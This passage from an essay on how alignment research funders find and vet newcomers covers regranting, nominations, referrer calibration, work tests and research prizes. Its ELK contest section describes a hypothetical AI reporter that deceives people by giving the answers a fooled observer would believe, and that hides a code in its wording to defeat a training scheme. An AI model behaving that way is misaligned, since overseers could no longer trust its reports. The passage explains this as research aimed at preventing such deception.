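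Unlike most funders, Manifund (2025) lets one regrantor make a grant alone, which is a pure champion rule, and the money can arrive in under a week. It argues that this encourages speculative grants that a committee would turn down. Manifund can veto a grant but says it will defer strongly to the regrantor. It also publishes every grant, with the names of both parties, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Outsiders can then see who funded whom, and a new researcher gets a public endorsement to show to other funders. Openness also lets people object. When Manifund announced its first regrantors, a commenter complained that a founder's partner had received $50,000 to give away despite having little experience. The founder replied that both of them worked on the site and needed to use it as regrantors do.

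The best argument for regranting is that it can reach people who wouldn't ask for funding. In 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure whether to ask the AI laboratories for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. According to Manifund, Long founded the research organisation Eleos AI a year later and has raised more than $2 million for it. Becker and another regrantor also invited nine people with ties to China to apply for small research scholarships, after a trusted source recommended them. The regrantors sought people out in both cases, but Manifund chose its success stories afterwards and published them to raise money. Its favourite is an early grant for developmental interpretability, whose recipient the first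 regrantor had already mentored.

The full list of grants is better evidence, because it includes the ordinary ones. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026. In the funding cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors made 146 grants totalling about $2 million, an average of about $14,000. Manifund had asked for small, early grants to people whom larger funders didn't know, but the eight projects that received the most got over half the money, and several of them were existing organisations. Regrantors with separate budgets also sometimes chose the same organisation. Five funded the research group Forethought in the same month, and four gave the non-profit Transluce $10,000 each in another month. One regrantor had wanted to support individuals who study scheming by AI systems, but gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure,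 which runs the forum LessWrong.

Regrantors did fund some conceptual work. One gave $40,000 to a project on world models, and three together gave $80,000 for research on acausal interactions, in which agents take account of each other's choices without any causal contact. Each amount would pay for about a year of one person's work, but the mathematician wants three years of funding.

### The plan for 2026

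For 2026, Manifund set out to raise between $2 million and $5 million. With the larger sum, it would give about 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. It also wants regrantors who work at AI laboratories to fund part of their own budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at laboratories, and it thinks they had good taste but lacked the spare money they have now. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* offers a related option to anyone with at least $50,000 to give. Manifund handles the contracts and payments, while the donor decides on the grants and publishes the reasons.

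Self-funded regranting should bring in more money from people who understand the research, and people may choose more carefully when some of the money is their own. But the original case for regranting was that a donor with money and little knowledge could hand decisions to someone who knew more. A self-funded regrantor is a donor with good administrative support, and she qualifies partly because she is rich. Laboratory employees also tend to meet people who do laboratory research, so they are more likely to come across a promising engineer than a specialist in dynamical systems who has never been to an AI conference.

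Manifund knows that its networks are narrow. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* names about 35 people, including six in the section for laboratory employees. The section for people who would bring in other fields, countries or age groups has one name, a student on leave to work at an AI safety centre, and Manifund says the list could use more such people. It is considering a scouting or referral programme, or a database of everyone in AI safety that a language model could search for people who ought to apply. The database would help find people in the field who are too shy to apply, but it would miss the mathematician because she isn't in AI safety yet.

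### Confidential nomination at the MacArthur Foundation

The MacArthur Fellows Program has used nominators since 1981. MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows* describes awards of $800,000 over five years, with no required reports, for 20 to 30 people in a typical year. Nobody can apply. The foundation invites a constantly changing group of nominators from many fields. MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows info sheet* (2014) explains that this lets the foundation search widely while keeping the number of nominations manageable. Staff ask specialists for their opinion of each serious candidate, and an independent committee then makes recommendations to the president and the board.

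The MacArthur Foundation keeps its nominators, evaluators and committee members anonymous so that they can speak frankly. It also asks them not to tell the candidate, because many more people are nominated than receive awards. Candidates therefore don't have to apply, and those who are good at promoting themselves gain no advantage. This also avoids the problem that Adda and Ottaviani describe, in which more weak candidates apply when scoring is noisy. But a candidate who doesn't know about her nomination can't correct a mistake or explain what she wants to do next. The process also takes at least nine months, normally more than a year and sometimes several years.

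Nomination also takes a very large network. The MacArthur Fellows Program receives thousands of nominations a year, according to Carruth's *Reflections and Results from Our Fellows Strategy Review*. In a review by outside consultants, MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program* (2024), 1,973 nominators answered a survey, 29% of those asked, which implies about 6,800 nominators. People who were invited to nominate but sent no name were mostly busy or couldn't think of anyone who met the criteria. The review found no need for major changes, but its evidence on selection came mostly from nominators and committee members, who can't say much about people nobody nominated.

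The mathematician would probably not win one of these fellowships, even with an enthusiastic nominator, because the criteria require a track record of significant accomplishments. A funder of newcomers can copy the search method without the criteria. It should probably also ask nominators something more specific than "Who is exceptionally creative?", which many experts can't answer. For example, a professor of dynamical systems might easily remember which former student kept asking what it means for a system to want something.

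### A way to mix the channels

Each channel misses people that another could find, so a funder with a few million dollars a year has good reason to use all three. No funder has tested the mixture below, and its proportions are guesses.

1. Start with the places where suitable people work and where the funder knows nobody, such as mathematics and philosophy departments in countries it has never funded. Advertise there, and keep the call open for two or three months.
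2. Use a first form that takes less than an hour. Ask what question the applicant wants to answer, what she has tried and where she got stuck. Have two people read every form, at least one of them a theorist, so that one puzzled reader can't end an unusual application.
3. Each year, ask 30 or so nominators for one or two names, and replace a third of them every time. Choose at least half from outside alignment. Write to the people they name and invite them to apply, since a nominee may not want to change fields.
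4. Give a few regrantors about $50,000 each, and choose them for the people they meet. Let them carry unspent money into the next year, which removes the reason for a rush in December. Require public reasons, and move money away from regrantors who don't use it.
5. Set aside a quarter of the grant money for applicants whom nobody in the network knows. An applicant counts as unknown if no member of staff, evaluator, regrantor or current grantee has taught her, worked with her or met her before she applied. With $2 million a year, this share would come to $500,000, enough to pay two people $80,000 a year for three years.
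6. Record how each candidate arrived, who already knew her and how many hours everyone spent on her, including regrantors and nominators. The Future Fund's comparison would have been much more useful with those hours in it.

The reserved share is the part people are most likely to dispute. If strangers are weaker on average, the reserve will pay for weaker research. But if evaluators may leave the money unspent whenever they are unsure, they often will, because they will nearly always be less sure about a stranger. A reasonable compromise is to keep the standard the same and spend more on finding out whether a stranger meets it. Money left at the end of a round can pay for wider advertising, or for work tests and short trial grants for unknown applicants, but it can't go to people the network already knows.

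## Judging how far to trust a recommendation

When an applicant has no record that outsiders can check, a funder usually turns to people who have worked with her. Not having a suitable referrer can then be enough to get the application rejected. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once rejected an application because the project would be good only if carried out exceptionally well, the applicant had no track record in the area, and no referrer whom the manager trusted to be calibrated could vouch for the applicant's ability. A referrer is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 70% of the many candidates she is 70% sure about turn out well.

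A physicist asked how the fund would assess someone with a doctorate in another field. The manager said she didn't expect newcomers to have a record in AI safety, and that some of the fund's most valuable grants paid smart people to move into it. She looked at whether their work was impressive by the standards of their own field, and at their credentials and references. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and to her impression after talking to them. Her standard was lower for a grant that let someone test whether the work suited them, because a success might lead to a lifetime of good research.

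The mathematician could therefore probably get a few months' funding without a trusted referrer. Not having one would hurt an application for three years of salary to work on an open-ended question, because that is closer to the kind of project that has to be carried out exceptionally well. The rule also depends on whom the manager knows, so an able applicant can fail it because the manager doesn't know her referrers.

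### What a referrer can know

An application shows reasoning that the applicant has already tidied up. A recommender who worked closely with her saw the earlier stages, such as what she did in the month after a proof failed. He may know whether she told her collaborators about the gap in the proof or tried to hide it, and which ideas in a joint paper were hers. These things matter more in conceptual research than in most work because she will spend so much of the grant stuck.

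Few referrers know both the person and the field. The mathematician's doctoral supervisor watched her think for four years but can't say whether her question about goals is a good one. An alignment theorist who has talked with her twice can judge the question but has seen little of how she works. A funder should ask each of them only about what they have seen, and should be wary of confident opinions from either about the rest.

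Manifund's grant for developmental interpretability involved both kinds of knowledge. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, particularly when the network changes abruptly. In late 2023, four regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because a donor may know that Hubinger is an expert but can't otherwise use what he has privately learned about other people.

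Richardson, who reviewed the grant for Manifund afterwards, admitted that he wasn't well placed to judge whether the research would succeed. He relied partly on endorsements from Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, two respected theorists, which is reasonable for someone who can't assess the mathematics. But Kosoy and Wentworth had endorsed a research agenda, while Hubinger knew how one of the people behind it worked. Only Hubinger's kind of knowledge would have helped predict whether the team would notice if the agenda turned out to be a dead end.

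The grant seems to have gone well. The team founded a research organisation, Timaeus, published many papers and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks, with low confidence, that the research has since answered the original question in the approach's favour. The later money is weak evidence that the endorsers were right, though, because Hoogland believes that the public backing from Manifund's regrantors played a significant role in winning it. When one funder's endorsement persuades the next, their agreement can't confirm the original judgement.

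### What distorts the report

A referrer may recommend a candidate because he likes her, shares her beliefs, dislikes criticising anyone, or has a stake in the research. A stake is easy to miss in a small field. For example, a theorist who has spent ten years on a definition of agency gains a colleague and some citations when a funder supports a newcomer who uses it. His praise can still be sincere, because he thinks people who agree with him have good judgement.

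Grant reviewers recognise these pressures. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 reviewers and applicants in France. Half had experienced or suspected conflicts over loyalty to a discipline, and 28 had experienced or suspected rivalry or cronyism. In *Peer reviewers’ dilemmas*, one reviewer worried that using what he knew about a familiar applicant would be unfair to the next one, whom he didn't know. Another thought that such knowledge led to better decisions, and dealt with the problem by telling the funder about it. Disclosure seems the better choice for a funder of newcomers, because referrers mainly offer private knowledge.

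Reviewers with a stake in the outcome can also be too harsh. *Community review* studied funding rounds in an open science community where 65% of the reviewers had competing projects. These reviewers gave significantly lower scores than the others. Rivalry may not explain the whole difference, because they also knew less about the projects they scored. Still, a funder that asks one applicant about another in the same round should discount criticism as well as praise.

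Referrers' reluctance to criticise is harder to measure, but they have clear reasons for it. The candidate usually chooses them, they lose nothing by praising her, and they may have to work with her for years. A funder can therefore expect nearly every report to be favourable, and it learns more from how specific the praise is than from how warm it is.

### Li's study of expertise and bias

The best evidence against ignoring everyone close to the candidate's work comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. She counted reviewers as related to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

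A plain comparison of applicants with and without related reviewers would mislead, because good scientists get more citations from everyone. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years, write most of the initial assessments and have more influence than temporary members, though the two groups have similar scientific records. Li found no sign that applicants cited by more permanent members had better applications, so a difference in their chances should come from the reviewers' influence.

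Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for this grant often describe research that is nearly finished, and they usually publish it whether or not they win. She matched each application to papers by the same scientist on the same topic that appeared within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them. She then counted the citations those papers eventually received.

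Each additional related permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1% of the average chance of about 21%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, which helped applicants regardless of quality. A proposal would have needed to be about a quarter of a standard deviation better to gain as much. But committees were also over 50% more responsive to quality when the applicant was related to a permanent member, so having an expert on the committee helped applicants with strong proposals and could hurt those with weak ones.

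To compare the two effects, Li estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts her estimate of the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

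Li's model also shows why biased advice can be useful. Let *U* be the value of the best other use of the money. An impartial reviewer recommends an application when its expected quality, given what he knows, is above *U*. A reviewer who gets a personal benefit *B* from seeing related work funded recommends it when

expected quality > *U* − *B*

Suppose a funder wants candidates who would score at least 70 out of 100, and a friendly referrer has a 10-point bias, so he recommends everyone he scores above 60. Some of the people he recommends will fall between 60 and 70, and the funder would rather refuse them, but his recommendation still rules out those he scores lower. If he doesn't recommend a candidate, he thinks she is below 60 despite wanting to help her. A lukewarm report from a friend therefore deserves more attention than a glowing one. If the bias is large enough, he recommends so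 many weak candidates that the funder does better to ignore his recommendations.

Li's study leaves out the people a newcomer would name as referrers, because NIH rules already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on her application. Li measured the effect of working on similar questions, which is probably a weaker tie than friendship or mentorship. Her results are a good reason to keep listening to someone from the candidate's own school of thought, but a funder can't use them to judge how far to trust the candidate's supervisor. Li also measured quality by citations, which are a weak guide to conceptual work.

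### Telling knowledge from loyalty

*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) offers a way to check whether an evaluator close to the applicant knows more than other evaluators. It stud
ies 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, where several reviewers score the same proposal. Reviewers who shared both citizenship and country of work with an applicant scored the project 0.164 points higher on a five-point scale than other reviewers, after allowing for how generous each reviewer generally was.

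These reviewers' extra scores were almost entirely at the top of the scale. They were one percentage point more likely to give the project a perfect score, which about 4.7% of first-round reviews did, and slightly less likely to give the lowest possible score. Better information should have led them to give more very low scores as well, because close knowledge also reveals bad candidates. Similar research topics and shared co-authors didn't explain the difference either. National loyalty seems the most likely explanation, although nobody could directly observe what the reviewers knew.

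The same test would work on a referrer with a long enough record. Someone who knows people well should sometimes judge them much more harshly than a stranger would. If a referrer has recommended fifteen acquaintances and described every one as exceptional, he may only mention people he admires, so the funder should ask him about some he didn't mention.

Knowing the subject well may have a different effect from knowing the person. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations. Li's reviewers knew whose work they were judging and tended to favour it. The studies differ in too many ways to show that knowing the names caused the difference, but a funder can cheaply get both views by sending an anonymous piece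 of the candidate's writing to a specialist and asking the people who know her about how she works.

### Letters and referred hires

Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014) combined studies of recommendation letters in college and graduate admissions and found only weak correlations with later performance. Letters added little to what test scores and earlier grades already predicted, except that they helped somewhat to predict who would finish a degree. This exception is relevant to a funder because finishing depends heavily on motivation, which a referrer has had time to observe.

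The evidence on job referrals is more encouraging. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran field experiments in an online labour market. Referred workers performed better and stayed longer than others, even in jobs they hadn't been referred to and where they worked without their referrer. Their referrers had evidently picked better workers.

However, referrers don't always use what they know. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) paid people in Kolkata to do a task and then to bring someone they knew. Some referrers received a fixed fee, while others earned more if the person they brought did well. Able participants brought better people when their pay depended on that person's performance. So both a referrer's ability and having something to lose from a bad recommendation matter. The tasks in both sets of experiments were short and easy to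 score, so the results are a poor guide to how much a referral would reveal about a theorist.

### When experts disagreed about MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tried to determine the value of theoretical alignment research by asking experts. It was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked MIRI for its best recent results in agent foundations and received five. Most concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

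Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss it.

Reviewers mostly thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They disagreed about one paper, and the outside reviewer of another thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They stressed the lack of supervision because they thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. Most also doubted that solving the problems MIRI works on would be crucial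 to making AI safe.

Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist, was the most optimistic of the advisers and had thought about these questions the longest. He had also collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff partly to keep his joint projects out of the review. It acknowledged that he might be more optimistic because he understood the problem better. He might also have been more optimistic because he shared MIRI's assumptions, and the reviews gave no way to tell which explanation was right.

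MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the work. For example, if reviewers had an 80% chance of being unimpressed whether or not there was real progress, a poor review should not change the funder's opinion. But a group with nothing to show could make the same prediction. A funder can test it by giving a few sceptics enough time for the discussion and seeing whether they change their minds. Dewey's 100 hours were a partial test of this kind, and they did not convince the funder.

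Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it had doubts about the assessment, and also because MIRI had played an early role in describing the alignment problem and it saw value in having different approaches in the field.

Open Philanthropy changed its position a year later. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years. A large part of the reason was one very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's newest result on logical uncertainty. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and the machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was comparably excited about the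 work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an unusually strong endorsement.

On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical, but the review made it more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Enthusiasm from one credible reviewer is decent evidence for a claim like that, but poor evidence that the research will probably succeed. It also helped that the reviewer's reputation came from a field with no stake in MIRI's agenda.

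There are two reasons to be careful with this example. The outside reviewers in 2016 had never seen logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential, so part of the apparent disagreement was about different work. A funder that keeps asking experts will also eventually find an enthusiastic one, so it should record how many it asked. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money later, including $7.7 million in 2020, but its later grants can't show that the enthusiastic reviewer was right. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that a committee's combined judgements set the amount of that grant.

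### Questions to put to a referrer

A funder should speak to two people the candidate names and at least one it finds itself, preferably someone who has disagreed with her. A conversation works better than a letter because the funder can ask for an example whenever an answer is vague. Asking for facts before opinions also helps, since a referrer who has already called her brilliant will choose examples that support that opinion.

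- How do you know her, and what would you gain if we funded her? Do you work on the same agenda?
- When was she last stuck for more than a month, and what did she do?
- Which idea in her work was most clearly her own? How much supervision did she have?
- What has she changed her mind about because somebody argued with her?
- How many people have you worked with closely at her stage? Where would you place her among them, and who comes just above and just below?
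- If this grant disappoints us, what will probably have gone wrong?
- Would you spend half a day a month working with her?

The ranking question is the most useful for limiting inflated praise. "One of the best students I've had" could mean first of forty or second of three, and naming the person just above the candidate makes the referrer think about a real comparison. The question about disappointment makes it easier for the referrer to criticise, because it implies that something could go wrong with any candidate.

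The funder should then ask for probabilities. "Will she do important work?" is no use for this, because nobody may be able to settle it for ten years. For the mathematician, a funder could ask how likely it is that, within eighteen months:

- she will still be working on what it means for a system to have a goal;
- she will have publicly abandoned at least one definition and explained why it failed;
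- a theorist from another school, who doesn't know her, will judge that her written work deserves a serious reply.

These events are modest, and a dull researcher could bring about the first two, but they are useful to ask about because somebody can check whether they happened. After each answer, the funder should ask how many of the last ten people the referrer would have recommended did the same. If he gives the candidate a 90% chance but says only four of those ten did it, he needs to explain what makes her different.

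Whoever speaks to the referrer should write down his answers the same day, before hearing from anyone else. They should note the date, how he knows the researcher, the exact probabilities he gave, and which claims rest on something he saw himself. They should also note whether he has discussed her with another referrer, because two people repeating one opinion count for much less than two separate opinions.

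The people who read these records also need some training. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes a brief training programme that raised a measure of agreement between reviewers from 0.61 to 0.89. A funder could have its staff rate a few old references together and discuss where they differ. Readers who agree can still be wrong, but when they disagree, a candidate's result depends on who reads her file.

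### Scoring the referrer later

When the eighteen months are up, the funder can score each probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the referrer gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a referrer who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three referrers each made one forecast for each of the same five candidates, and the event happened for three of those candidates.

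| Referrer | Forecast for each of the three successes | Forecast for each of the two failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Cautious | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Discerning | 80% | 30% | 0.06 |

A cautious referrer who gives each of five candidates a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated if three succeed, but his estimates don't help a funder choose among the five. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager was right to want calibrated referrers, and a funder should also want referrers who can distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones.

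Someone with no ties to the referrer or the grantee should decide whether each predicted event happened. A mentor can make his own forecast come true by helping the grantee, which is good for her but makes him look like a better judge than he is. Scores based only on funded candidates leave out everyone the funder turned down, so the funder should check on them too when the event is public.

The main difficulty in judging a referrer's forecasts is that there are usually too few of them. If a perfectly calibrated referrer gives ten candidates a 70% chance each, between five and nine will succeed more than nine times in ten, so a funder can identify only very bad judges from ten forecasts. Most referrers will recommend only one or two people. For referrers it consults often, a funder can build a record faster by asking them each year to forecast how a dozen existing grantees will do, including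 some they didn't recommend. With everyone else, it should give more weight to the events they describe than to the probabilities they offer.

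## Designing and reading a work test

In a work test, the funder gives every candidate the same kind of problem and sees what they do with it, whereas a referrer can only describe what they have already seen. The test helps most with candidates who have no referrer the funder trusts.

Some parts of theoretical research can be done in a few hours. A candidate can read about an unfamiliar problem and explain why it is hard, find a counterexample to a proposed solution, or turn a vague idea into a formal definition and try it on examples. Assessors can score this work reasonably well even when they disagree about where the field should go, because they can usually agree on whether a counterexample works.

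A work test can't show whether someone will choose good problems over several years, because the funder chooses the problem and has to pick one on which people can make progress in an afternoon. The mathematician who wants to study goals may have to decide in her second year whether to abandon a definition she has worked on for months, and nothing in a ten-hour test resembles that decision. Yudkowsky's warning about fields with fast feedback also applies to work tests, since the funder judges the results within days.

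### How well tests and interviews predict performance

The best evidence comes from ordinary employment. Personnel psychologists long relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of work samples at 0.54. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) re-analysed the evidence and lowered the estimate to 0.33.

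They disagreed with earlier researchers mainly about a statistical correction. Most studies test people who already have the job, and these people may differ less in ability than applicants do because the employer turned the weakest applicants away. A narrower range of ability makes any correlation look smaller, so earlier researchers scaled their results up. But they often calculated the correction from studies of applicants, where the range can shrink a lot, and applied it to studies of current employees, where it usually shrinks very little.

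For work samples, 53 of the 54 studies tested current employees, so Sackett and colleagues left this correction out. They corrected only for errors in measuring performance:

corrected validity = observed validity / √reliability

Reliability here is how closely two measurements of the same person's performance agree. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings and 0.80 for objective measures raised the average correlation from the observed 0.26 to 0.33. Critics complain that this approach leaves most of the estimates uncorrected for range restriction, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

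| Method | Estimated validity | Value it should exceed in nine settings out of ten | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The last column gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is also the better performer. Assuming that scores and performance follow a joint bell curve, this chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the validity. A work sample therefore picks the better candidate about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

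In a structured interview, interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers on an agreed scale. This predicts performance much better than an open conversation, which should worry funders who rely on their impression after a friendly call. Years of experience predict performance only weakly, which is good news for newcomers. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that measures designed for a particular job tend to do better than general measures of ability or personality.

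None of this research is about theorists. Many of the studies cover simpler jobs, and supervisors agree less about performance in complex jobs, where the reliability of their ratings is about 0.48. Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples are unsuitable for jobs that people learn after being hired. The mathematician would learn most of the alignment she needs after getting the grant, so a test for her should supply all the background and ask for something she can already do, such as reasoning carefully about a definition.

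Work samples may also make the group selected less diverse. In the American data, the average gap between Black and white candidates was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. A funder looking for people others have overlooked should be careful about rejecting anyone on a test score alone.

### The ELK contest

The most useful example from alignment theory is a contest held in early 2022, because the organisers published the rules, the winning ideas and some of their own mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, offered prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer.

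ARC explained the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's defences, and people watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the people watching see only a diamond. But to forecast that picture correctly, the predictor probably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

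The obvious solution is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but people can only train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. A reporter that honestly translates the predictor's information would do just as well on those cases as what ARC calls a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the person is fooled, which is when people most need an honest reporter.

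ARC treated research on this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which this training would still produce a human simulator. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already listed. A proposal could still qualify if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000.

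This format makes proposals easier to score, because assessors only have to look for a counterexample rather than decide whether a proposal will matter in ten years. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy praises ARC's method for this reason. He thinks people can easily spend years on "fake progress" in most alignment theory, whereas ARC rejects an idea as soon as anyone can think of a way for it to fail.

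One good answer came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000, the largest award in the first round. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the last two attempts, because almost the same thing happened, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The trainer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed.

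ARC's counterexample was that the predictor might store its description of the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored but completely changes what it describes. An honest reporter would then have to make sudden jumps too, so the penalty could favour the simulator. Although the idea failed, proposing it took understanding, and seeing why it failed took more.

### What the results say about the entrants

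ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 (about 16% of proposals), and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an especially promising or surprising idea. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC said they converged more than it had expected. The contest therefore found people who could quickly reach ideas the experts already had, which is a valuable ability in a newcomer but different from having ideas the experts lack.

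ARC chose between a prize and an honorable mention by how much it had to assume to break a proposal. *ELK contest submission*, by Varma, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, made the predictor depend on the reporter's answers, so that a reporter that threw information away would make the predictions worse. Several entrants had similar ideas. However, a reporter could hide a code in its answers, for example by varying the wording. ARC gave an honorable mention to proposals that a simple code like this would break, and a prize to those that blocked simple codes, so that ARC had to imagine a more elaborate one.

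Even with this rule, the scoring was rough. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value. A funder with fewer expert readers should expect at least as much inconsistency.

In an online discussion, one of ARC's staff gave a rough guide to how long a promising candidate might need. Someone with a technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science, but no experience of alignment might be a good fit if she produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, with ten spent reading, ten clearing up confusions and ten looking for an idea. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment might need two to eight hours, and many working researchers could probably do it in under an hour. He added that a good researcher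 might well take longer. A funder should therefore treat success as better evidence than failure, and should ask how much candidates knew beforehand when comparing their answers.

Another difficulty is that a proposal can merit a prize even if the person who wrote it isn't excited about it as progress. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says that Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but that he couldn't receive the money because he sat on ARC's board. Karnofsky said that they weren't solutions he would be excited about as progress on alignment. He had almost no formal technical education and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total, which suggests that people can pass such a test without credentials. But he had also discussed alignment with Christiano many times, which most entrants couldn't do.

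According to Karnofsky's essay, ARC held the contest mostly to find people it might hire. Jacob Hilton is the clearest success. He won $10,000 for his own proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel, and by June 2023 ARC listed him as a permanent member of its theory team, where he still works. But he has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, so ARC could have noticed him without a contest. Several other winners, including Krakovna and Abram Demski, were already alignment researchers. Their success suggests that the test measured something real, but it doesn't show how well the test would distinguish between beginners.

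ARC has also used more ordinary methods. When the contest began, it was hiring through one- to two-hour interviews and a paid, day-long work sample. A later ARC notice describes a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a 30-minute call and a day of interviews at the office. Puzzles are much quicker to mark than 197 research proposals, but they are less like the research itself.

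### ALTER's prize for people who need little guidance

ARC gave entrants a lot of help, answering basic questions in public and telling people who sent an outline whether they were on the right track. A funder might instead want to know who can manage without help, especially if it plans to pay someone to work unsupervised for three years.

ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, offered a $50,000 prize for a substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda by October 2023. This agenda is a mathematical approach to alignment that starts from idealised agents such as AIXI. The organiser held the contest mainly to hire people to continue the work. She promised no mentoring, and saw it as an advantage that the prize would identify researchers who could work with minimal guidance. But she expected to comment on well-written research proposals, and contestants could ask technical questions online.

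The organiser would choose three finalists, and four judges would then give each of them 0 to 4 points. ALTER would pay the main prize only if a finalist reached 12 of the 16 points. An unusual submission could therefore win even if one sceptical judge gave it zero, but only if the other three gave it full marks. One judge's enthusiasm wouldn't be enough to win the prize, whereas it would be under a champion rule.

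ALTER's test is closer to real research than ARC's, because contestants had months and had to produce new mathematics. Those who lose also give up much more time. An ELK entrant could stop after a weekend, having at least learned something about the problem. Someone who spent two months on a theorem for ALTER and came fourth got nothing. This favours people already paid to think about alignment. After an earlier alignment prize, one observer said that, as far as he could see, none of the 16 awards had gone to anyone with a full-time project outside the field. One of the winners replied that he had developed his entry in his spare time, alongside other research and coursework. So it was possible to win while doing other work, but the mathematician would need savings or a tolerant employer.

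A funder could keep most of the benefit by separating the stages. It could ask each applicant for a short plan, pay the five or six who wrote the best ones for a month's work, and leave them alone until the end.

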